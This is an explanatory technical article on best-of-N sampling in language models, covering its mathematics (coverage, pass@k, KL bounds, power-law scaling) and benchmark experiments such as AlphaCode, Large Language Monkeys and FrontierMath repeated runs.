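# Best-of-N sampling in language models: how it scales, what it costs, and where it stops when the model lacks the knowledge

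## What best-of-N sampling is and why it serves as a baseline

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without changing it. A program asks the model the same question N times, scores each answer, and returns the one with the highest score. Researchers call this extra computation test-time compute because it happens when the model is answering, after training has finished. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) describes best-of-N as a widely used method of using test-time compute. Researchers commonly use it as a baseline for newer methods.

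Best-of-N sampling can only return an answer that the model produces at least once in N tries. How much this matters depends on how the model spreads probability over possible answers.

### From token probabilities to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

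P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a problem, including the wrong ones. Together, these probabilities form the base distribution. The single-sample success rate, p, is the chance that one sampled answer is correct, and it equals the sum of the probabilities of all the correct answers.

To sample an answer, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, has the model compute new probabilities, and repeats until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* that drawing token by token is mathematically the same as drawing a complete answer from the base distribution. Randomness makes repeated sampling worthwhile, since a program that always took the most probable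 token (greedy decoding) would get N copies of one answer.

Two common settings reshape the probabilities before each draw. Temperature divides all the logits by a constant. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution as it is, values near 0 approach greedy decoding, and very high values approach a uniform choice among all tokens. Top-p truncation, also called nucleus sampling, keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold, and discards the rest. Here is the effect on an invented vocabulary of three tokens:

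| Setting | "six" | "three" | "eight" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.415 | 0.322 | 0.263 |
| Temperature 1, top-p of 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |

The softmax never outputs exactly zero, so at any temperature above 0 every string of tokens keeps some probability, however tiny. Truncation can reduce an answer's probability to zero, as in the last row, and then no number of samples will produce it.

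The best temperature depends on how many samples one plans to draw. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that one of their models did best at a temperature of 0.2 when it had one try at each programming problem, and at 0.8 when it had 100. They attribute this to diversity, since only one of the 100 tries has to work and varied attempts are more likely to include a success than near-copies of the likeliest one. This empirical pattern seems solid. Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature*, have since derived an optimal temperature that also rises with the number of samples, but their result depends on an added requirement that diversity rise too. Without that requirement, the number of tries would not change which distribution is best for a single problem, because whatever raises the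 chance of success on one try also raises the chance of at least one success in any number of tries.

### The algorithm and a worked example

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, write best-of-N as an algorithm of three lines:

1. Draw N answers independently from the model, all for the same prompt.
2. Give each answer a score.
3. Return the answer with the highest score.

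The scorer, which supplies the score in step 2, is either a checker or a reward model. A checker tests correctness directly by running a proof checker, comparing the answer with a known solution, or running a program on test inputs and checking its outputs. A reward model is a trained model that predicts how good an answer is, and its predictions can be wrong.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person get? Suppose that N is 4 and that a reward model scores each answer between 0 and 1. The samples and scores in this example are made up.

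| Sample | Working | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 12 = 48; 48 ÷ 16 = 3 | 3 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 4 × 2 × 12 = 96; 96 ÷ 16 = 6 | 6 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 4 × 2 × 12 = 96; 96 ÷ 16 = 8 | 8 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 4 × 12 = 48; 48 ÷ 16 = 3 | 3 | 0.30 |

Best-of-4 returns sample 2, which is correct. If the reward model had failed to detect the bad division in sample 3 and scored it 0.90, the method would have returned 8, even though sample 2 had the right answer. If the program had drawn only samples 1, 3 and 4, no scorer could have picked the right answer, because none of them contains it.

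Majority voting, a related method, needs no scorer and returns the most frequent final answer, which is 3 in this example. Another alternative is to use the extra computation for a longer chain of reasoning within a single answer, where later steps can build on or correct earlier ones. Best-of-N doesn't allow this between samples because each is generated without access to the others.

### Coverage, selection and cost

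The example can fail because no sample is correct or because the scorer passes over a correct one, so it helps to measure two things. Coverage, usually written pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. Selected accuracy is the share of problems for which the chosen answer is correct. It can't exceed coverage, because the scorer can only choose from the samples.

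Chen and colleagues measured both on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with unit tests that check each program's outputs on sample inputs. Their model Codex-S solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample each. With 100 samples per problem, it produced at least one program that passed the tests for 77.5% of them. When they instead chose one of the 100 without the tests, by taking the program with the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%. Choosing by log-probability therefore gained about 7 percentage points over a single sample, while a perfect checker would have gained about 40. A paper that reports only pass@k gives the result for a perfect checker.

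A benchmark average also hides how much problems differ in difficulty. For three example problems from HumanEval, Chen and colleagues give single-sample success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 for a related model, the 12-billion-parameter Codex. One sample is usually enough for the easiest problem, but only about one in 200 samples is correct for the hardest.

Computation grows roughly in proportion to N. Waiting time doesn't have to grow with it, because the samples are independent and a server with spare capacity can generate them all at once. Jacobson and colleagues point out that on a busy server some samples may have to queue, and that even when all of them run in parallel, the batch finishes only when its longest answer does.

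### Early history

The idea behind best-of-N sampling is older than large language models. Welleck and colleagues trace it to parsing and speech recognition, where a system listed its N most probable candidates and a further scoring step reordered them. The modern version draws random samples instead and usually scores them with another language model.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used best-of-N sampling to summarize Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They trained a reward model on human comparisons between summaries. Their main method was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights so that its outputs score higher. As a simple alternative, they sampled N summaries at a temperature of 0.7 and kept the one the reward model scored highest. They also used best-of-N to compare scoring methods. They selected the best of up to 2,048 summaries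 according to each method, then asked people to judge the quality of the selected summaries. As N grew, summaries selected by ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference text, stopped improving sooner and at a lower quality than those selected by the reward models.

Three more OpenAI papers followed in 2021. Chen and colleagues made pass@k, which they adopted from Kulal and colleagues (2019), the standard measure for code. Cobbe and colleagues used GSM8K to train "verifiers", reward models that estimate the probability that a solution is correct. Picking the top-ranked of 100 solutions improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger, but accuracy began to fall beyond 400 samples. They labeled the training solutions by the final number alone, so a solution that reached the right answer through bad reasoning counted as correct.

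The last of the three was WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searches the web before answering. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used a reward model to pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 answers. Human judges preferred the best-of-64 answers to single answers from the same model 68% of the time. When the model was instead trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model, judges preferred its answers to the original model's 58% of the time. Nakano and colleagues make fairly clear that the comparison was uneven. Best-of-64 used far more computation per question, and each attempt could visit different web pages, so some of the gain may have come from finding more information rather than from choosing better among answers.

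### Why other methods are measured against it

Best-of-N is attractive mainly because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Any improvement must come from answers the model could already produce, so researchers can use it as a baseline. If a more elaborate method does no better with the same compute, its added complexity has brought no measurable benefit. Best-of-N is also easy to try because it doesn't require fine-tuning the model with reinforcement learning, which took Stiennon and colleagues about 320 GPU-days for their largest model. Where no checker exists, it still requires training a reward model, which can also be expensive.

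Best-of-N also requires very little tuning beyond choosing N, a scorer and the sampling settings. Nakano and colleagues list the absence of hyperparameter tuning among the possible reasons why best-of-N beat reinforcement learning in their experiments. The scale of the scores doesn't matter, because only their order decides the winner. Doubling every score, or taking its logarithm if all are positive, leaves the winner unchanged. The method needs only finished answers, so it works with a commercial model available only over the internet.

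Finally, the procedure is simple enough for exact analysis. Stiennon and colleagues give a formula, depending only on N, for how far selection moves the output distribution from the base distribution. Few methods that retrain a model have a comparable formula. A useful baseline must also be strong, and best-of-N is often hard to beat. Welleck and colleagues cite the AlpacaFarm experiment, in which the best of 1,024 samples was competitive with a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback.

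### Which model the base distribution belongs to

The base distribution is the distribution of whichever model generates the samples. The term can be confusing because many researchers use "base model" to mean a pretrained model, one trained only to predict text. Huang and colleagues define their equivalent term, "base policy", to include models that have been fine-tuned or trained with reinforcement learning. None of the four early papers sampled from a purely pretrained model in its main experiments.

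The choice of model can greatly change the result. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-3 models solved close to 0% of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem, while the 12-billion-parameter Codex, fine-tuned on public code, solved 28.8%. Anyone who claims that sampling cannot produce some answer therefore has to name the model.

Further training does not always help, either. When Cobbe and colleagues kept training a model on the same GSM8K problems, the share of problems it solved in one guess kept rising fairly steadily, but the share it solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few passes over the data and then dropped. The model had become overconfident and its samples too similar. Test-time training is a different method from best-of-N because it updates the weights on attempts at the problem being solved, which changes the base distribution between attempts.

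### What "the model lacks the knowledge" can mean

If 1,000 samples contain no correct answer, saying that the model "lacks the knowledge" could describe any of three situations, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

The simplest case is missing knowledge, which is information that is in neither the model's parameters nor the prompt and can't be inferred from them. An example is the winning numbers of a lottery drawn after training ended. A sample can still match them by luck, but only a checker with access to the result can identify that sample. The usual remedy is to supply the information, as WebGPT does when it copies text from a web page into the prompt.

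A model can also store knowledge that it rarely produces. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and the model gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The reference answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in 1,000 samples. Yet when the researchers added it to the list of candidates, a probe, a small classifier trained to judge correctness from the model's internal activations, ranked it first. The model therefore contained information favouring the full answer that sampling did not bring out. The example is slightly imperfect, because the samples did include the shorter answer "Volvo", which the grading also accepted.

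A derivable answer is one that the model can work out from what it has learned, given enough correct steps, even though the answer was not in the training text. For example, the equation 1,432 × 293 = 419,576 may never have appeared in the training data, but a model that has learned to multiply digits, shift and add can work it out, and each new sample is another chance to get every step right. Writing out the steps makes a large difference. Cobbe and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of GSM8K problems when fine-tuned to give full solutions, but only 5.2% when fine-tuned to state the final answer directly.

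## The mathematics of drawing N samples

With a perfect scorer, the success rate of best-of-N depends only on the base distribution and N. Real scorers make mistakes, so the success rates below are upper limits.

### One problem and a perfect checker

A single sample is wrong with probability 1 − p. Because the samples are independent, all N of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one is correct is whatever remains:

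P(at least one correct) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Two of the HumanEval problems that Chen and colleagues describe have single-sample success rates of 17% and 0.5%. Ten samples include a correct program 84% of the time for the easier problem and 5% of the time for the harder one. With 1,000 samples, the chance of at least one correct program for the harder problem rises to 99%.

The number of samples N that gives a 95% chance of success satisfies (1 − p)^N = 0.05, so N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is very nearly −3, so N is about 3/p.

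| p | Chance with 100 samples | Chance with 10,000 samples | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.997% | over 99.999% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 63.4% | over 99.999% | 299 |
| 0.0001 | 1.0% | 63.2% | 29,956 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.00000001% | 0.000001% | about 3 trillion |

If each sample independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N samples succeeds is roughly Np while N is far below 1/p, so doubling the samples nearly doubles it. At N = 1/p, the chance is about 63%. Every further 1/p samples cut the chance of failure to about 37% of its previous value. Raising the chance of success from 95% to 99.9% therefore takes only a little more than twice as many samples, whereas a problem with a p ten times smaller needs about ten times as many to reach the same chance of success.

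The same formula can be used to estimate an upper bound on p when every sample fails. If p were 0.003, 1,000 samples would all be wrong about 5% of the time, so an experimenter who sees 1,000 failures can be fairly confident that p is below 0.003. The experimenter still can't tell whether p is one in 10,000, one in a trillion or exactly zero.

### Samples that avoid repeating each other

Independent sampling is somewhat wasteful, because a second copy of a correct answer adds nothing. A program could instead coordinate its samples so that they repeat each other less, while each one taken alone still follows the model's distribution. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *QuasiMoTTo*, prove a limit on how much this can help:

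P(at least one of k samples correct) ≤ min(1, kp)

The probability that at least one of k samples is correct can't exceed kp, where p is the probability that each sample is correct, because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities. Independent sampling falls furthest short of this limit when k = 1/p, where it succeeds about 63% of the time, while a perfectly coordinated sampler could succeed every time.

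A line from 0 to 1 can be divided into one segment for each possible answer, with each segment's length equal to that answer's probability. Ordinary sampling drops k points on the line at random. The most effective version of QuasiMoTTo spaces k points evenly, then shifts them all by the same random amount, wrapping around at the end of the line. Each point is still equally likely to land anywhere, but two points can't land in the same segment if it is shorter than 1/k.

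Li and colleagues tested this method on arithmetic puzzles, mazes, Sudoku and one-dimensional pattern puzzles, using Qwen models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters. The method matched the coverage of independent sampling with 25–47% fewer samples, and often came close to the theoretical limit. The outputs were at most 280 tokens long, and Li and colleagues leave long chains of reasoning to future work.

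The savings are useful, but the bound limits them. Any such scheme needs at least 0.95/p samples for a 95% chance of success. Independent draws need about 3/p, so coordination can reduce the number by a factor of about three at most. When p is 10⁻¹², even a coordinated scheme needs at least 950 billion samples.

### Graded scores

Many tasks have better and worse answers instead of right and wrong ones. To see how the best score grows with N, suppose that the scores of a model's answers follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and measure them in standard deviations above the average. The expected score of the best of N samples is then

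E(best of N) = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

φ(x) is the density of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a sample scores below x. The formula accounts for one sample scoring x, the other N − 1 scoring less, and any of the N being the highest. The integral has no simple closed form for general N, but it is easy to compute numerically. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates it up to N = 200, and *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) gives values for much larger samples. The last column below is a common approximation.

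| N | Expected best score | Gain from the last tenfold increase | √(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.97 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.73 | 3.72 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.61 | 4.29 |

Each tenfold increase in N requires ten times as many additional samples as the previous one but raises the best score by less, because the chance that a sample scores above t falls rapidly, roughly as e^(−t²/2). The best of N samples tends to score near the value that only one sample in N exceeds, so setting e^(−t²/2) equal to 1/N gives the approximation √(2 ln N) for the best score.

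DasGupta and colleagues recommend dropping this approximation unless N is enormous, because it is too high. Even at a billion samples, it gives 6.44, while the true value is 6.09. But it correctly shows that for very large N, doubling the gain requires raising N to roughly the fourth power.

Scores need not follow a bell curve, and the shape of their distribution strongly affects how much a larger N helps. If there is a maximum score, the gains stop once a sample reaches it. If exceptional answers are more common than a bell curve predicts, a large N helps more.

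*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) analyzes a different case, a simple regression model whose answers are numbers scattered around a target. With a perfect scorer, the closest of k guesses lies at a distance from the target proportional to 1/k, so the expected squared error falls as 1/k². Doubling the samples cuts that error to a quarter, a much larger improvement than the table shows. But the advantage of drawing more samples over collecting more training data shrinks as the task gets harder.

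### How far selection can move the distribution

Best-of-N changes the probability of each answer, and there is a simple limit to how much. The method can only return an answer y if at least one of the N samples is y. By the same one-step argument as before, the probability of that is at most N times the probability of y under the model:

P_N(y) ≤ N × P(y)

This N-fold cap holds for every answer and every scorer. If an answer has a probability of 10⁻¹² under the model, best-of-1,000 will return it, on average, in at most one of every billion runs.

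*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact probability of returning each answer when no two answers have the same score. The probability of returning y is the probability that all N samples score no higher than y, minus the probability that they all score lower. For example, a model might have three possible answers, good, middling and bad, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. With N = 4, the method returns the good answer with probability 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59, the middling one with 0.8⁴ − 0.3⁴ = 0.40, and the bad one with 0.3⁴ = 0.01. Selection roughly triples the probability of the good answer, which is less than the fourfold maximum. An answer gets close to the maximum only when it scores best and is so rare that the batch almost never contains it twice.

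A standard summary of the whole change is the KL divergence. To compute it, take the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, take the logarithm, and average over the answers that best-of-N returns. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and base-2 logarithms give it in bits. Since no ratio can exceed N, the divergence can't exceed ln N. A more careful calculation lowers the limit slightly:

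KL ≤ ln N − (N − 1)/N

The correction arises because the winner is not always at the very top of the distribution. Each answer has a rank u, the share of the model's answers that score no higher. For a single sample, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the winner of N samples, u has density N u^(N−1), which reaches its maximum of N only at u = 1. The average of ln(N u^(N−1)) over winners is ln N + (N − 1) × (the average of ln u). Since the average of ln u over winners is −1/N, this equals ln N − (N − 1)/N.

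| N | KL bound in nats | KL bound in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.65 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 8.56 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 18.49 |

Stiennon and colleagues, and many papers after them, treated this formula as the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound and that the true value can be far lower. In their simplest example, a model gives two answers with equal probability and one is better. Best-of-N can at most return the better answer every time, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N gets. The formula gives 5.93 nats at N = 1,024 and keeps growing with N.

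The derivation above assumes that every answer is so rare that samples never repeat. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is nearly exact when N² times the probability of the likeliest answer is far below 1. This condition plausibly holds for long texts and moderate N, since two long samples rarely match word for word. It fails for short factual answers, such as "BMW", to which Gemma 2 gave a probability of 0.76.

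The divergence also limits the gain in score. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that if the scores follow a bell curve, the average can rise by at most √(2 × KL) standard deviations. With N = 1,000, the limit is 3.44 and best-of-N achieves 3.24. The limit applies to any method with the same divergence, including reinforcement learning, so the slow growth in the table of scores isn't specific to best-of-N. Another method could do only slightly better at the same divergence, unless very high scores are more common than the bell curve predicts.

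### Why benchmark averages improve more slowly than single problems

For a single problem, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially with the number of samples, k. Across a benchmark, however, researchers often find that the negative logarithm of average coverage follows a power law, falling in proportion to k^(−b) for some constant b. When coverage is close to 100%, this quantity nearly equals the share of problems still unsolved.

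*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed up to 10,000 attempts per problem by Pythia models, a family of pretrained models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on 128 problems from MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark. On each problem, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts k, as the formula predicts, but the average over problems followed a power law. The paper attributes this difference to variation in p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Many problems have a very small p, and these make up most of what remains unsolved when k is large.

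Suppose that p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a benchmark's problems. A problem with the average p of 0.5 takes only seven samples to push the chance of failure below 1%. For the whole benchmark, the share left unsolved after k samples is the average of (1 − p)^k over all values of p, which is 1/(k + 1), so getting it below 1% takes 100 samples. The easy problems are solved in the first few samples, and after 100 nearly all the remaining failures come from problems with p of a few percent or less.

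More generally, after k samples most of the unsolved problems are those with p below about 1/k. If the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), then the share of problems with p below 1/k is proportional to k^(−b), which is the power law. Schaeffer and colleagues prove this. They also prove that, under mild conditions, a power law in the average implies that the distribution of p has this shape near zero. Halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/b) times as many samples, which is 4 times as many for b = 0.5 and 16 for b = 0.25.

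Some benchmarks have too few very hard problems to produce a power law. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) adapts the proof to show that the unsolved share falls faster than any power law if the density of problems drops to zero fast enough as p approaches zero. A finite benchmark must also leave the power law eventually if the model can solve every problem in it. Once k is well above 1/p for the hardest problem, the decline becomes exponential because no harder problems remain to slow it.

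Forecasting results at large k from a few samples per problem is therefore risky. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that distinguishing a problem with p = 0.25 from one with p = 0.75 barely improves such a forecast, and proposes using the sampling budget on the hardest problems instead.

### The ceiling from unsolved problems

More samples never solve a problem on which the model has p = 0. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *When More Sampling Hurts* that as the number of samples grows, coverage rises toward 1 − π₀, where π₀ is the share of problems with p = 0. If 5% of a benchmark's problems have p = 0, coverage can't exceed 95%, no matter how many samples you draw.

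Problems with p = 0 are hard to identify in practice. In one set of samples that Bay and Yearick analyzed, Llama-3-8B-Instruct covered 98% of a set of MATH problems with 10,000 samples per problem. For the remaining 2%, p could be zero, or it could be one in 100,000. The two cases look almost the same at 10,000 samples, and only a much larger run or a different kind of test could distinguish them.

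Majority voting has a lower ceiling because the vote settles on the model's most probable final answer as the number of samples grows. Its accuracy therefore approaches the share of problems for which that answer is correct. Suppose that a model gives the correct answer to a problem 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. With enough samples, the vote will almost certainly return the most common wrong answer, even though a set of 20 samples contains the correct answer 99.9% of the time. If each wrong answer had a probability below 30%, the vote would settle on the correct answer instead.

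Bay and Yearick measured the gap between coverage and majority voting on 256 samples from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, a subset of MATH. Coverage reached 88%, while voting leveled off at 45% after about 64 samples. On GSM8K, with 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage rounded to 100% and voting reached 87%. The title of their paper somewhat overstates these results. Voting does get worse with more samples on problems where the most common answer is wrong, but average accuracy on MATH-500 leveled off rather than collapsing, and stayed well above the 27% accuracy of a single sample. These limits on voting don't affect best-of-N with a perfect checker, which needs the correct answer to appear only once.

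### Guessing a fact that the model never learned

The same arithmetic applies when the model lacks a fact and can only guess. If the fact is equally likely to be any of 2^b possibilities, it contains b bits of information, and a guess is right with probability 2^(−b). *DecompRL* (2026) applies the same conversion to problems in general, measuring difficulty as −log p.

A randomly chosen four-digit code that appears neither in the training data nor in the prompt has 10,000 possible values, so it contains 13.3 bits of information and p is 0.0001. According to the earlier table, a 95% chance of at least one correct sample requires 29,956 samples. A program could do this easily if it can test every guess. A twelve-digit code contains 39.9 bits, and p is 10⁻¹². It requires about three trillion samples, which would take around 95 years at 1,000 guesses a second. Each additional digit multiplies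 the number of samples by ten, so tripling the length of the code from four digits to twelve makes the search 100 million times as long.

These figures assume that the model guesses evenly. A real model probably favors some codes, such as 1234, but on average that doesn't help against a random code. Its probabilities for the 10,000 codes can't add up to more than one, so the average p can't exceed 0.0001. Favoring some codes also wastes samples, since the model repeats guesses that have already failed. But if the model knows that the four digits are a day and a month, only 366 possibilities remain, the missing information shrinks to 8.5 bits, and about 1,100 samples are enough.

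Independent sampling is also less efficient than guessing without repeats. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) proves that with n checks and one right answer, the best possible chance of success is the combined probability of the n + 1 most likely answers. For the four-digit code, a program that never repeats a guess needs 9,499 checks and one final guess for a 95% chance, about a third of what best-of-N needs.

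A checker that can test parts of an answer can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. *Best-of-Evidence* (2026) illustrates this with a code of M binary digits. Testing one digit at a time takes M tests, while there are 2^M whole codes to try. For M = 40, that is 40 tests against about a trillion candidates. Best-of-N can't search this way because it scores only whole answers and never uses one result to guide the next guess.

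#### Whether the limit is one of logic or of cost

The probability p of drawing a correct answer can be above zero even when the model never learned the fact. Without truncation, every string within the length limit keeps some probability, including the correct code, a correct date or a proof that nobody has written, so someone who keeps sampling will eventually draw it. The limit is therefore usually how many samples one can draw, unless truncation has made p exactly zero.

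A tiny p differs from p = 0, but the difference matters little in practice. If the correct answer needs 20 particular tokens and the model gives each a probability of 1%, then p is 10⁻⁴⁰. A 95% chance of drawing that answer at least once would require about 3 × 10⁴⁰ samples, more than any conceivable computer could draw.

#### Where the information comes from

If best-of-N finds the four-digit code, all the information about the code comes from the checker. The model's 29,956 guesses would have had the same distribution whatever the code was, so anyone reading the list without the checker would learn nothing about which guess to use.

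*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves a limit on how much information selection can add. Choosing one of N fixed candidates amounts to naming a number between 1 and N, so it conveys at most log₂ N bits about the checker. That is at most 3 bits for eight candidates and 20 for a million. Each doubling of N adds at most one bit, which is why the 40 bits of a twelve-digit code require about a trillion samples. The limit covers only the choice itself, so a program that also reported every candidate's score could convey more. The argument fails if the checker has already influenced the candidates, for instance through training.

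A checker is useful only if testing an answer is easier than finding one. A combination lock meets this condition because anyone can try a code without knowing the right one. For a historical date, the obvious checker is a reference work that contains it, so it would be simpler to look up the date and put it in the prompt.

A checker can be most useful when the model can derive the answer, because reasoning can make p far larger than it would be for a blind guess. Suppose that a calculation with a twelve-digit result takes 50 steps, and the model gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others. A sample gets every step right with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. About 580 samples then give a 95% chance of at least one correct result, compared with about three trillion for a twelve-digit code that the model can only guess.

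## Benchmark experiments with exact checkers

Researchers draw many samples on real problems that have an exact checker to find out how often p is very small and whether it is ever exactly zero. These questions can't be answered from the mathematics of drawing N samples alone. The tests and answer keys used as checkers contain mistakes, and correcting them has changed some results considerably.

### AlphaCode and a million programs per problem

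Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, sampled up to a million programs for each programming-contest problem. They trained models with 300 million to 41 billion parameters on public code, then on past contest problems. To vary the samples, they requested half in Python and half in C++, and put random topic tags and difficulty ratings in the prompts.

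Contests penalize wrong submissions, so AlphaCode could submit only ten programs per problem. It first ran every program on the problem's example tests, which eliminated about 99% of them. It then grouped the remaining programs by their outputs on further inputs and submitted one from each group, starting with the largest. The best model solved 34.2% of held-out problems this way. In ten simulated contests, AlphaCode's average ranking was within the top 54.3% of participants, roughly the median.

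On about 10% of the problems, none of the samples passed even the example tests, which is easier than solving the problem.

Li and colleagues also had to improve the tests before they could trust results from so many samples. They read one passing program for each of 50 problems that one of their models had apparently solved. With the original contest tests, 62% of these programs were wrong. With about 200 tests per problem, most of them newly generated, the figure fell to 4%, although many of the accepted programs were still too slow for a real contest. A similar check on HumanEval found that 30% of passing programs were wrong. Weak tests inflate the solve rate more as N grows, because one wrong program that passes is enough to count the problem as solved.

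### Estimating pass@k from a finite set of samples

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw k samples per problem and count the problems with at least one success. The result is noisy, and every value of k needs a new experiment. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number of samples, n, count the correct ones, c, and compute for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k samples that contain no correct sample. Averaging the result over problems gives the benchmark's pass@k.

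Suppose 2 of 10 samples are correct and we want pass@3. There are 120 ways to choose three samples from the ten, and 56 of them use only the eight wrong ones, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. This estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into the formula 1 − (1 − p)³ gives 49%. That shortcut is too low on average because it amounts to drawing from the ten samples with replacement, so the same wrong sample can be drawn more than once.

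The estimator works only for k up to n. If c is 0, the estimate is 0 for every k, even if more samples would have included a success. When k equals n, each problem scores either 0 or 1, so one lucky sample can change a problem's score from 0 to 1. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, draws 256 samples per problem and reports the curve at k = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, so the estimate for any single problem is noisiest at k = 256.

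### Up to 10,000 samples on five benchmarks

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, ran the first broad study of how coverage grows with the number of samples. They drew 10,000 samples per problem on GSM8K, MATH, AlphaCode's CodeContests and MiniF2F, a set of mathematics problems that a model must prove in the proof-checking language Lean. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues that a model must fix by editing the code, they drew 250 samples per issue, each a whole session of reading and editing files.

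| Model | Benchmark | Coverage with 1 sample | Coverage at the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 samples) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 samples) |
| Eight Pythia models, 70M to 12B | CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000 samples) |

The SWE-bench result attracted attention because the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 82.9% coverage with 100 samples, which left about 22 of the 128 problems unsolved. With 10,000 samples, two remained, so 100 times as many samples cut the number of unsolved problems by a factor of about 11.

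Many of the curves rise almost in a straight line over several orders of magnitude when k is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Brown and colleagues fitted them with the power law that comes from mixing easy and hard problems. The fit was good for most models and tasks but poor for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F. Models from the same family had curves of similar shape, shifted sideways, so a weaker model needed a roughly constant multiple of a stronger model's samples.

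The Pythia models on CodeContests are the clearest exception to the growth in coverage. Each of the eight models produced 1.4 million programs for the 140 problems, and none passed. Brown and colleagues suggest this is because Pythia had trained on less code than the other models, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

The models in this study and the difficulty of its benchmarks are now out of date. High-school mathematics still challenged AI systems in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on open problems, but by the end of 2025 they were solving problems meant for top human experts. More recent repeated-sampling experiments therefore use much harder problems.

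### Repeated runs on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist several hours. The answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so a model has almost no chance of guessing them. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 of these problems, as well as 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can search the web.

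| Runs | GPT-5 | Gain from doubling (points) | ChatGPT Agent | Gain from doubling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | | 27% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 | 34% | 6.9 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 | 40% | 5.9 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 | 45% | 4.8 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 | 49% | 4.0 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 | | |

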